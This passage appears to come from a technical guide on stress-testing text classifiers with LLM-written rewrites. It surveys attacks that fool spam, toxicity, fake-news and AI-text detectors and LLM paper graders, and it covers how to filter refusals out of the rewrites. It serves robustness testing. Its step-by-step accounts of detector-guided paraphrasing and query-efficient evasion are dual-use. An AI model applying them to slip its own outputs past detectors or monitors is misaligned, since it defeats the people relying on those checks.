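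A single instruction can still work when it asks for a useful change of register. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) started with 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all classified correctly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the emails in professional language with better grammar, then discarded refusals and corrupted outputs, which left 189 variants. The table shows how many variants got past each classifier and the share of legitimate English emails it wrongly flagged in another of their tests.

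| Victim classifier | Phishing variants that got past | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% |

The last column reverses the order of the classifiers. Grok-3 flagged every rewrite, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the legitimate emails. A classifier that labels everything as phishing would have a perfect score against this attack. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a tester should always report the error rate on harmless texts alongside the attack success rate.

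### Several models with separate roles

An attacker can find out why the classifier assigned a label and adapt the rewrite accordingly, instead of giving the language model the same instruction for every text. Sultana and colleagues designed two such attacks, Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec) and Static Deceptor (StaDec). Both use only the victim classifier's label, not its score.

DyDec uses a language model in four roles. In the experiments, the same model normally filled all four and also served as the victim classifier, with a different prompt for each role. A reasoning model explains why the original text might have received its label, for example because a message contains "free offer". A "red" model turns the explanation into rewriting instructions for that text. An attacking model follows the instructions and writes a variant. A similarity checker, an LLM judge, then rates how close the variant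 is to the original from 1 to 10.

The attack succeeds if the classifier changes its label and the rating reaches a threshold, which was 7 with GPT-4o as the judge and 6 with Llama-3-70B. Otherwise, the reasoning model explains the failure, the red model revises its instructions, and the attacking model tries again, for up to eight rounds of feedback. For each original text, the attack submits at most about ten texts to the victim classifier, far fewer than most word-substitution attacks do.

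StaDec leaves out the reasoning and red models. The attacking model gets the same general instructions every time, and the only feedback it receives after each attempt is whether the variant fooled the classifier and whether it was similar enough to the original text.

The researchers tested both attacks on 100 spam text messages, 300 other spam texts, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 false political statements. These are the success rates on the texts that the victim classifier had labeled correctly:

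| Task | GPT-4o, DyDec | GPT-4o, StaDec | Llama-3-70B, DyDec | Llama-3-70B, StaDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

DyDec cost an average of 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, and StaDec cost 1.5 cents. The extra spending would greatly improve a tester's success rate against GPT-4o only on the spam text messages. On the other four tasks, DyDec's success rate was at most 5 percentage points higher than StaDec's.

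Many of these successes are probably not adversarial examples in the strict sense. In one case, the original statement held a congressman responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a solar company that later failed. The reasoning model's output correctly noted that the decision was not up to a single congressman. The attacking model then rewrote the statement to say that the congressman had "supported" the guarantee, which is a different claim and may well have a different correct label.

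The hate speech results have the same problem. In a published example, the red model is told to remove any hateful or offensive language from a tweet. A tweet rewritten this way should no longer count as offensive, so the classifier may be right to change its label. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their hateful and toxic variants tended to be less aggressive than the originals. Many of the spam variants had a placeholder instead of the link or phone number, and a real spammer would have to put the original back.

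The success rates also depend on the judge. StaDec did better than DyDec on the spam tasks with Llama-3-70B, but many of its variants were short fragments of the originals that Llama had rated as very similar to them. When GPT-4o wrote and judged the variants instead, with a different threshold, DyDec's success rate against the same classifier, Llama-3-70B, fell from 100% to 60.9% on the political statements and from 86% to 53% on the toxic comments.

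To test whether DyDec's successful variants would fool other models, the researchers submitted them to smaller, mostly specialized classifiers. Between 68% and 100% of the variants succeeded again, depending on the task and on which model had written them. These percentages exclude the original texts on which DyDec had failed. When GPT-4o rewrote spam text messages, 86.3% of the successful variants succeeded again, or about 44% of all the messages attacked.

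The transfer rate for hateful tweets was 100%. The classifiers may share a weakness, but the rate would also be high if the rewritten tweets were no longer hateful. Someone has to check the labels before a high transfer rate can be treated as evidence of a strong attack.

*RADAR* (2026), a later system for detecting fake news, also turns a classifier's decisions into advice for the next rewrite. The advice is a written critique that identifies suspicious passages and explains why they seem suspicious. The system trains the classifier on the rewrites, and both the rewriter and the classifier can use real news articles as evidence.

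### Guidance from the classifier's score

If the attack can see the classifier's scores, a generator can learn from its unsuccessful rewrites.

One way to use the score is to put it into the prompt. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, did this to attack GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as graders of research papers. In each round, the generator saw its earlier paraphrases of a paper's abstract along with their grades, and wrote eight new ones that might get a higher grade. The attack discarded any that were unnatural or too far from the original. After 32 rounds, it returned the paraphrase with the highest grade. The search would work the same way with a classifier's score in place of the grade.

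The original papers had an average grade of 4.2 on one conference's 0-to-10 scale. Plain paraphrases, which the generator wrote without seeing grades, raised the average to 4.6. The guided search raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the generator and how much of the paper it could see. Three doctoral students compared 64 guided paraphrases with the originals and rated how well they preserved the meaning. Their average ratings were 1.7 to 1.8 on a 0-to-2 scale, about the same as for plain paraphrases.

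Grades vary from one review to the next, so picking the highest of many can make an attack look better than it is. Results from models not used in the search are more reliable. Averaged over five conferences, those models graded the original papers at 2.7 and the rewritten ones at 3.2 to 3.8. The models used in the search graded the rewritten papers at 4.2 to 4.5.

The score can also guide the model as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each at random from the likely candidates. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a detector of AI-written text to make the choice. The paraphrasing model proposes likely next tokens, the detector scores the text so far with each one added, and the attack keeps the token that makes the text look most human. The result remains readable because every candidate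 is a plausible continuation.

This takes many queries. A 300-token text needs 3,000 if the detector scores ten candidates for each token. In practice, the attacker has to run the guiding detector on their own computer and hope that the finished text also fools the target detector.

Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors. They set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, then measured how many machine-written texts it caught. In the table, the guiding detector is OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large, so the first row shows a direct attack and the others show how well the attack transfers to other detectors.

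| Detector | Original texts caught | After plain paraphrasing | After guided paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (trained classifier) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base (trained classifier) | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR (trained to resist paraphrasing; unrelated to the 2026 system) | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| KGW (watermark) | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
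| Unigram (watermark) | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (word statistics) | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR (word statistics) | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

The researchers summarize these results as relative drops. A fall from 76.8% to 14.2%, for example, is a relative drop of (76.8 − 14.2) / 76.8, or about 82%. The average relative drop was 87.88% with guidance and 30.27% with plain paraphrasing. When they used each of three other detectors for guidance, the average drop was between 81% and 87%.

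Relative drops can exaggerate the effect on detectors that were already weak. RoBERTa-Large's detection rate fell by 100%, but it had caught only about one text in six before the attack. In absolute terms, the eight detectors on average caught 47% of the original texts, 28% after plain paraphrasing and 8% after guided paraphrasing. Plain paraphrasing accounts for almost half of the total fall, mostly because it removed much of the watermarking, the statistical patterns that a model can leave in its output.

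Two detectors caught slightly more texts after plain paraphrasing than before. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) attributes such apparent gains to how researchers measure them. They usually paraphrase only the machine-written texts, so the test does not show how many paraphrased human texts the detector would flag.

GPT-4o rated guided paraphrases only slightly lower in quality than plain ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, plain paraphrases averaged 4.75 and guided ones averaged between 4.45 and 4.54, with 87% of the guided paraphrases rated 4 or 5. No humans rated the paraphrases, and GPT-4o could be lenient. It gave full marks to a paraphrase that changed an upgrade "only available for initial support" to one "only accessible through limited channels".

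These results may not carry over to other kinds of classifier. A machine-written text is still machine-written after another machine has paraphrased it, so the attack cannot change the correct label. In sentiment classification, the attack can change the label, because when a classifier's score guides the rewriting of a negative review, the token that most raises the positive score will often make the review itself more positive. Testers who use this method on sentiment or hate speech should expect to discard many more variants.

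Some attackers train the generator itself. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a paraphrasing model for fooling several detectors while staying close to the original meaning. At the same false-positive rate of 1%, the four detectors in their main test caught an average of only 2.4% of machine-written texts, and the attack also worked on detectors not used in training. They describe the overlap in meaning only as "nontrivial", so some of the paraphrases may not be valid. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a similar method with separate rewards for evasion and meaning. Training takes many queries, but afterward the generator can rewrite new texts without querying a detector.

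### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the victim classifier returns and how often the tester can query it.

| Method | Output it needs from the victim | Queries per original |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | Label | One per variant |
| StaDec or DyDec | Label | Up to about 10 |
| Scores in the prompt, as in Kaneko's search | Score | About 2,000 in his experiments, partly because he graded each paraphrase eight times |
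| Score-guided writing | Score for every candidate token | Thousands, usually to a local substitute |
| Trained generator | Score during training | One per variant after training |

A single instruction is a sensible start for any test because it is cheap and shows how the classifier handles ordinary rewording. If the tester sees only labels and has around ten queries per text, StaDec is the natural next step. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) also allowed its human and machine attackers around ten attempts. DyDec is worth the extra money mainly for texts on which StaDec fails. If the tester sees scores and has a larger budget, they can include earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt, and a few rounds may be enough.

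Score-guided writing works for developers who can run their own classifier as often as they like. To test an outside service, they need a substitute classifier, and attacks developed on a close substitute may still fail against the real one. Becker and colleagues trained copies of hate speech classifiers that agreed with the originals on 92% to 95% of texts. When they ran TextFooler against the copies and submitted only the resulting texts to the originals, typically 21% to 52% succeeded, compared with 80% to 99% in direct attacks. A classifier that withstands such a test may still be vulnerable to someone who can query it directly.

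Word substitution works well for a sentence or two but can take thousands of queries on a long article, while the number of queries for a rewrite does not depend on the text's length. However, a longer rewrite has more places where a fact can change. The tester can limit this risk by rewriting only one influential part, as Kaneko did with the abstract, or by splitting the rewrite into small edits, as Przybyła, McGill and Saggion do in their TREPAT attack.

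Whichever method testers choose, they should compare it with plain paraphrasing that has the same number of attempts. If one plain rewrite succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of n rewrites succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The phishing rewrites succeeded against GPT-4o 4.2% of the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts per email would succeed at least once on about 35% of the emails. The real figure would probably be lower, because repeated attempts tend to succeed on the same, easier texts. Even so, an attack that succeeds on 35% of texts with ten attempts at each may have gained little from the classifier's outputs.

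Testers also need to measure these rates on their own classifier, because the rates can carry over poorly to newer models and other tasks. The language models attacked in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and PromptAttack's rate fell from 75.2% to about 1% in two years.

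## Splitting a rewrite into small edits when queries are limited

A language model's rewrite usually changes more than is needed to fool the victim classifier. One change may be enough, and each additional change risks altering the meaning. TREPAT, an attack that Przybyła and colleagues designed for a limit of 50 queries, splits the rewrites into small changes and uses a beam search, like those in word-substitution attacks, to find the few needed to fool the classifier. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) used TREPAT as one of its test attacks.

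### From a text to a list of edits

TREPAT first splits the text into fragments, cutting at line breaks, then between sentences, then at commas, colons, dashes and quotation marks, as long as the pieces have at least 60 characters. The small models in the experiments often left out parts of long sentences and lost the meaning of shorter pieces for lack of context.

A language model then rewrites each fragment. Its instructions are to produce five versions, change as little as possible, and include no other text in the reply.

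Next, TREPAT compares each rewrite with its fragment using the Wagner-Fischer algorithm, which computes the edit distance between two sequences. Here the sequences consist of words and punctuation marks instead of characters. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turns the first i words of the fragment into the first j words of the rewrite. Then

d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ],

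where c is 0 if the two words at positions i and j are the same and 1 if they differ. The algorithm fills in a table of these values and traces the cheapest path back through it, which gives a list of operations. TREPAT joins neighboring operations into a single edit.

The example in the paper is the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A small version of Google's Gemma rewrote it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." The cheapest path has five replacements and one deletion, which join into three edits:

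1. "rise of" becomes "surge in"
2. "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
3. "discontent" becomes "unease"

Without the joining, an attack could replace only "is" with "has" and produce "has resulting in". An attack that replaces only single words could not make the second edit.

Before the search, TREPAT discards edits that only add or only delete words, because they often come from a phrase that the model has moved. If a rewrite moves "in 2011" from the start of a sentence to the end, for example, the comparison produces a deletion and an addition. Applying only the deletion would lose the date, and applying only the addition would repeat it. TREPAT also discards edits that change more than two-thirds of a fragment or more than one-third of the whole text.

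### Searching through the edits

None of the steps so far queries the victim classifier. The search does, once for each variant. With the three food-price edits, it can build these variants from one or two edits, and a seventh from all three:

| Edits | Variant |
|---|---|
| 1 | The recent surge in food prices is resulting in widespread discontent. |
| 2 | The recent rise of food prices has caused widespread discontent. |
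| 3 | The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread unease. |
| 1 and 2 | The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread discontent. |
| 1 and 3 | The recent surge in food prices is resulting in widespread unease. |
| 2 and 3 | The recent rise of food prices has caused widespread unease. |

"Unease" is milder than "discontent", so a strict judge might reject any variant that contains the third edit. If the first edit alone changes the label, the attack can stop there and keep "discontent", which was not possible with the original rewrite because it made all the edits together.

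TREPAT runs a beam search with a width of 5. It ranks the variants by how far they lower the classifier's score for the original label, and it stops as soon as the label changes. It never edits the same stretch of text twice. If it runs out of edits, the language model rewrites the best variant found so far, and the search continues with the new edits.

Przybyła and colleagues chose that width because one rewrite typically yields about five edits. Five rewrites of every fragment yield many more, and 20 edits that don't overlap can be combined into more than a million variants. With 20 edits, the first round of the search takes 20 queries and the second could take up to 85, so a 50-query budget runs out partway through the second. On long texts, the attack mostly tests variants with one or two edits.

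### The BODEGA score and its four tasks

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT with BODEGA, the framework behind their 2023 benchmark. It covers four tasks, each with two labels, credible and not credible:

| Task | Text | Average length | Not credible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | 24 words | It uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | 41 words | The evidence refutes the claim |
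| Rumors | A Twitter post with its replies | 320 words | The first post spreads a rumor |
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | 709 words | Journalists rated its source as hyperpartisan |

The attack may edit any part of the text. In fact checking, that includes the evidence, on the ground that anyone can edit Wikipedia.

The BODEGA score of a variant is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

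BODEGA score = label change × semantic similarity × character similarity

The first factor is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it does not. The second comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The third is 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with failures counted as 0.

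The first food-price edit takes six character changes, and the longer of the two texts has 70 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/70, or about 0.91. The complete rewrite takes 28 changes, which gives 1 − 28/69, or about 0.59. If both changed the label and both had a semantic similarity of 0.9, the single edit would score 0.82 and the complete rewrite 0.53. The score therefore penalizes a faithful paraphrase for using different words. That makes sense for an attack that should leave a text looking untouched, but a tester interested in paraphrases should look at the label change and semantic similarity separately.

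The label-change factor also counts texts that the classifier originally got wrong. This matters little for fact checking, where the BERT classifier in Przybyła and colleagues' benchmark had an F-score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.94, but it matters more for propaganda, where the F-score was 0.64.

### Results with 50 queries

The experiments compared TREPAT with BERT-Attack in two forms, the usual one and one that skips the ranking of words and replaces them in random order. The third competitor was BeamAttack, which also replaces words but finds them with a beam search. There was also a simple version of TREPAT that inserts each rewritten fragment whole, without splitting it into edits. The table shows how often each attack changed the label of a BERT classifier:

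| Task | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random order | BeamAttack | Full TREPAT | Simple TREPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 34.6% | 34.6% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact checking | 30.9% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumors | 5.3% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack fails on every news article because it uses one query per word to rank the words. An average article has 709 words, so the attack uses up its 50 queries before it replaces any of them. Without a query limit, it changed the label of 90% of the articles in the earlier benchmark, using an average of 910 queries on each. In fact checking, ranking 41 words leaves only about nine queries for replacements. If all the failed attacks on that task used all 50 queries, the successful ones took an average of about 39 queries with BERT-Attack and 13 with full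 TREPAT.

Splitting the rewrites preserved more of the meaning but changed fewer labels. In fact checking, the average semantic similarity of the successful variants was 0.82 for full TREPAT, 0.73 for the simple version and 0.76 for BERT-Attack. The simple version still had a higher BODEGA score than the full one in fact checking (0.38 to 0.33) and on news articles (0.26 to 0.17), but a lower one on propaganda and rumors.

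A tester who plans to check every variant for validity may prefer the simple version, which changed the labels of 261 of the 405 fact-checking texts, compared with 180 for the full version. It would yield more valid adversarial examples unless its label-changing variants were valid less than 69% as often as those of the full version. Validity could easily be that low on propaganda sentences, where the semantic similarity of the simple version's variants averaged only 0.54.

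Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the other attacks when limited to 10 to 100 queries, but at 250 queries BeamAttack began to benefit from its wider search. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adapt BeamAttack to small query limits as thoroughly as they adapted BERT-Attack, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

The choice of language model made little difference. Among six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, none did best on every task, and the smallest did best on rumors and news. The researchers chose OLMo-7B because of its openness. The prompt mattered somewhat more. The instructions that worked best moved a text away from its usual register, asking for an informal style for news, propaganda sentences and encyclopedia claims, and a formal one for tweets. On news articles, asking for a less formal style gave an average BODEGA score of 0.18, compared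 with 0.14 for a plain request to rephrase, and semantic similarity was almost the same.

Larger victim classifiers were not reliably safer. Full TREPAT changed the label of 34% of the fact-checking texts when the classifier was a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, fewer than for BERT. On propaganda texts, it changed slightly more labels for Gemma than for BERT.

### How readers judged the edits

Word-replacement attacks had already done badly with human readers when Przybyła and colleagues developed TREPAT. The evidence came from InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition in which six teams attacked three classifiers on the BODEGA tasks and on tweets about COVID-19, with no limit on queries. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, ranked the teams by BODEGA score. They then had people read 100 successful fact-checking variants from each team and decide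 whether the meaning had survived:

| Team | Main method | Average BODEGA score | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Replacing words | 0.75 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack) | Replacing words | 0.71 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, splitting words | 0.49 | 62% |
| Palöri | Replacing words | 0.48 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replacing words | 0.38 | 96% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 99% |

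The two teams with the best scores kept the meaning least often. Their attacks changed details such as years and places, which can make a supported claim false. In the earlier benchmark, for instance, BERT-Attack changed "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film", an edit after which the classifier is right to change its label.

Fact checking is the hardest case, because a single digit can decide whether a claim is true. A news article can be changed more without losing its meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring BERT-Attack variants for each task in their benchmark and found a large change of meaning in one news article, five fact-checking texts and eight rumor threads.

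The BLEURT scores did not reveal the problem. On the classifier that supplied the human readers' samples, average semantic similarity was 0.82 for OpenFact and 0.84 for TextTrojaners, not far below the 0.89 for SINAI. Full TREPAT's 0.82 in fact checking is therefore weak evidence that its variants are valid.

Przybyła and colleagues asked two linguists to compare TREPAT's variants with those of the strongest competing attack. The sample had 350 cases in which both attacks had changed the label: 165 propaganda sentences, 100 fact-checking texts, 41 rumor threads and 44 news articles. The linguists saw the original and the two variants in random order, with the changes highlighted, and chose which variant better preserved the meaning and which read more naturally. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Both linguists judged the same quarter of the cases. Where both made a clear choice,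 they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT, leaving out the cases without a clear choice:

| Task | Better meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Fact checking | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumors | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 75.0% | 59.4% |

The preference on meaning is consistent across the tasks. The naturalness judgments are nearly even for propaganda and rumors, and the linguists disagreed too often for small differences to mean much. Neither column shows how many variants are valid, because the better of two variants may still be bad. If only 11% of a competitor's variants kept the meaning, an attack could win most comparisons even if most of its own variants changed the meaning.

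In the published examples, TREPAT changed "we failed to recall that they know nothing at all about catholicism" to "we forgot that they don't have a clue about catholicism", a good informal paraphrase, while BERT-Attack produced the ungrammatical "they knows". But a TREPAT edit can clash with text that the model had rewritten differently, causing repetition, as in "an american 1986 american movie".

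In one example of such repetition, the claim is that the American football player Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence is that the team selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT's version mentions the draft twice but omits the team. Przybyła and colleagues present this as unnatural repetition, but the evidence no longer connects Kaepernick to the team, so the correct label may have changed.

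### Hidden scores and crude language

TREPAT needs the classifier's numerical score to tell which edits bring it closer to changing the classifier's decision. Users of a real content filter would typically see only whether it had rejected their post. Przybyła and colleagues deliberately accept this limit because it makes the method useful to the services that run such filters but not directly useful to attackers.

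Some attacks that see only labels work with few queries, but they replace words. Guo and colleagues' LBA starts by making enough random word replacements to change the label. It then keeps trying other replacements in the same positions, favoring positions where earlier changes worked, and restores original words where it can. With 50 queries, it changed BERT's label on 90.7% of short film reviews. However, GPT-4o gave the original label to only 66.2% of the altered reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. Ten volunteers who labeled a sample made with 100 queries agreed with the original label 70.4% of the time.

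*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction. It starts from the unaltered text and looks for a small set of words that, if kept, usually keep the label the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the set is "great" and "character". It then replaces those words first. Since TREPAT prepares its edits without querying the classifier, a tester who sees only labels could try a similar search on TREPAT's edits instead of on single words.

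A different search would not solve the problem of crude language. Language models often avoid writing anything sensitive, toxic or vulgar, and they replaced such passages with euphemisms that didn't suit the context and strayed too far from the original. TREPAT's limits on the size of an edit keep most of these euphemisms out of the results, but leave the search with fewer edits for the texts that are most important for a hate speech or harassment filter to catch.

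## Removing refusals and corrupted outputs

Suppose a tester asks a language model to paraphrase a toxic post, and the model replies, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that." A script submits this reply to the victim classifier as a paraphrase, and the classifier correctly labels it harmless. The script checks only whether the label changed, so it records a successful attack.

Such errors can make up most of the reported successes. If the generator refuses 20 of 100 toxic posts, and 12 of the other 80 rewrites are real adversarial examples, the script reports 32 successes instead of 12. Repeated attempts make this worse. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being a refusal, about 40% of the originals will receive at least one refusal within ten attempts. Most searches stop as soon as the label changes, so one refusal can end a search that would have found a real adversarial example on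 a later attempt.

The script can also wrongly count a refusal as an attack that the classifier withstood. This can happen when the refusal quotes the offensive words, because the classifier may still label it toxic. Sultana and colleagues found that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, gave a toxicity score of 0.966 to a sentence telling people not to use a certain slur.

### What can go wrong with a reply

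Refusals are only one kind of failure. Most of the examples in the table are invented replies to a request to paraphrase "The idiots who run this forum should quit, and the lazy moderators should go first."

| Failure | Example | Test | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "Sorry, I cannot assist with that." | Refusal detector | Record it and drop it |
| Partial refusal | "The fools in charge here should step down. Please remember to be respectful online." | Refusal detector, applied to the whole reply | Cut the advice if it stands apart from the rewrite, otherwise drop the reply |
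| Introductory phrase | "Here is a paraphrase of the post:" | Search for common openings and labels | Cut the phrase and keep the rest |
| Empty reply or placeholder | "(Blank)" | Minimum length and a list of known placeholders | Retry once, then drop |
| Truncation | "The fools in charge here should step down, and the" | Stop reason reported by the model service, missing final punctuation | Retry with a higher length limit |
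| Repetition | "The fools in charge the fools in charge the fools in charge" | Share of word sequences that occur more than once | Retry once, then drop |
| Wrong language | An English sentence with a Chinese word in the middle | Language detector, search for unexpected scripts | Retry once, then drop |
| Unchanged copy | The original with one comma missing | Comparison that ignores case, spaces and punctuation | Retry once, then record that there is no variant |
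| Answer instead of a rewrite | "Have you tried writing to the owners of the forum?" | LLM judge that sees both texts | Retry once, then drop |
| Same reply to many originals | A line about the model's training data | Count of identical replies | Correct the prompt and rerun the batch |

The placeholder "(Blank)" comes from *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the open model Vicuna-13B to write toxic and non-toxic versions of the same sentences. The stray Chinese text comes from *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025), which used nine open models to rewrite toxic texts in German, French, Spanish and Russian. One of them, the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, occasionally inserted Chinese characters, even though the prompt told it to answer only in the language of the original. Qwen 2.5 also produced more of the preferred rewrites than any other model, so even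 a generator that writes well overall can need this check.

The last row of the table also describes a real case. Sultana and colleagues wanted to know whether paraphrasing a suspicious text before classifying it would undo an attack. They gave adversarial texts to GPT-4o with a prompt that earlier researchers had recommended, and it consistently returned the line "You have been trained on information available until October 2023." This reads like a paraphrase of an instruction to the model rather than of the submitted text. A new prompt that simply stated the task produced usable paraphrases.

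The line is fluent and polite and contains none of the usual refusal phrases, so many filters would let it through. A spam filter would presumably label it harmless, so every copy would count as a success in an attack on that spam filter. A tester can catch this kind of failure with one line of code that counts identical replies to different originals.

Unchanged copies do less damage. A deterministic classifier gives a copy the same label as the original, so the copy only wastes a query. But if the victim classifier is a language model whose answers vary randomly, a copy can receive a new label by chance.

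Partial refusals are harder to classify. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) defines a partial refusal as a reply that carries out the task but adds safety warnings or moral advice, and counts it as a refusal. In a robustness test, the added text can change the label by itself. For example, a toxic sentence followed by a plea for respect may score as less toxic than the same sentence alone. If the advice is separate from the rewrite, the tester can cut it, submit what remains, and discard the label the classifier gave to the uncut reply.

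A softened rewrite, such as "I disagree with how this forum is run", is a usable text rather than a refusal in this sense, though its correct label may no longer be toxic. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) defines refusal more broadly and includes replies that stay on the topic of a harmful request but leave out the specifics that someone could act on. That definition makes sense for a study of whether models give harmful help, but in a paraphrase test it would prevent the tester from counting refusals and softened rewrites separately.

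### Phrase rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of chatbots, lists three common ways to detect refusals: a list of phrases, a classifier trained on refusals, and a general language model used as a judge.

*SLDR* (2026), a paper about protecting models from harmful fine-tuning, gives a phrase rule in full. The program converts the reply to lowercase and flags it if it contains any of six strings: "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" or "it's important to". The rule is easy to understand and takes almost no computation, but it works poorly on paraphrases of ordinary posts. It would flag "I can't believe they cancelled the match" and "a sorry excuse for a mayor", but miss "I'm unable to help with this request" and "can’t" with a curly apostrophe.

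A tester can reduce false alarms by ignoring any phrase that already occurs in the original text. Searching only the first sentence of the reply also helps, but it misses partial refusals that put the advice at the end. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses a longer list of phrases, which includes "I don't" and "an AI language model", and has people read the replies afterward.

Phrase lists can miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared three detectors on 200 replies from 32 models. Human readers judged 94 of the replies to be refusals. A list of 31 phrases caught only 53 of these, mostly because the others used indirect language. Of the replies the list flagged, 93% were refusals. Its overall accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 90% for a judge model trained on refusals and 94% for GPT-4o with only a prompt.

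*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a smaller gap on replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90% of the replies, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 96.3%. Most of WildGuard's disagreements were over replies that partly complied. The two studies used different phrase lists and models, so a tester cannot assume that a list with 90% accuracy in one setting will do as well in another.

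Moskovskiy and colleagues trained their own refusal classifier for *SynthDetoxM*. They took random requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations and had two language models write both ordinary answers and refusals. For the refusals, they prompted the models to reply politely in a given language, with an explanation related to the topic of the request. This probably helped the classifier recognize refusals that don't use stock phrases. The researchers then trained XLM-R base, a small multilingual model, on this data for one epoch. They don't report the classifier's error rate.

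The refusal classifier's training data also differ from the texts in a robustness test. An angry post about a football club resembles neither a chatbot's helpful answer nor its refusal, so it is hard to predict how the classifier will label it. *Measuring What Matters* warns that ready-made refusal classifiers may miss the refusals typical of a particular application, and that testers may have to train their own on replies from that application.

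As a further safeguard, Moskovskiy and colleagues ranked the rewrites by the product of two scores, one for non-toxicity and one for similarity to the original. A refusal usually has a low similarity score, and an unchanged copy of a toxic text has a low non-toxicity score. Only the similarity score is useful for testing a toxicity classifier, because the variants are supposed to stay toxic. It can't replace a refusal detector, though, because a refusal may mention the subject of the original. For example, "I can't rewrite a post that insults forum moderators" may score higher than a good paraphrase that shares few words with the post.

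Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, needed to remove refusals from a large set of social media posts edited by language models. They found that an LLM judge worked better than keywords or other text patterns. They asked the judge, Llama-3.1-70B, "could the text itself be a social media post?" If so, it is not a refusal, even if it moralizes. A reply that addresses the user, for example by apologizing, citing safety policies or explaining why it doesn't comply, is a refusal. Empty and meaningless replies also count as refusals. The judge must answer only yes or no.

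This question avoids the main weakness of phrase rules, because "I can't believe they cancelled the match" could be a post. But the judge gets only the reply, so it can't detect when the reply answers the original instead of rewording it. For example, "I think the moderators do a fine job" could also be a post. Moral advice added after a rewrite will often pass for the same reason. A tester who wants paraphrases should give the judge both texts and ask separately whether the reply is an attempt to reword the original and whether it adds anything addressed to the requester.

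Tsirtsis and colleagues run the judge twice on each reply, with some randomness, and discard the reply if either run flags it. If one run misses 10% of refusals, two independent runs miss only 1%. False alarms also increase, so if one run wrongly flags 2% of good rewrites, two independent runs wrongly flag about 4%. Both effects are smaller in practice because two runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. They do not report the judge's error rate.

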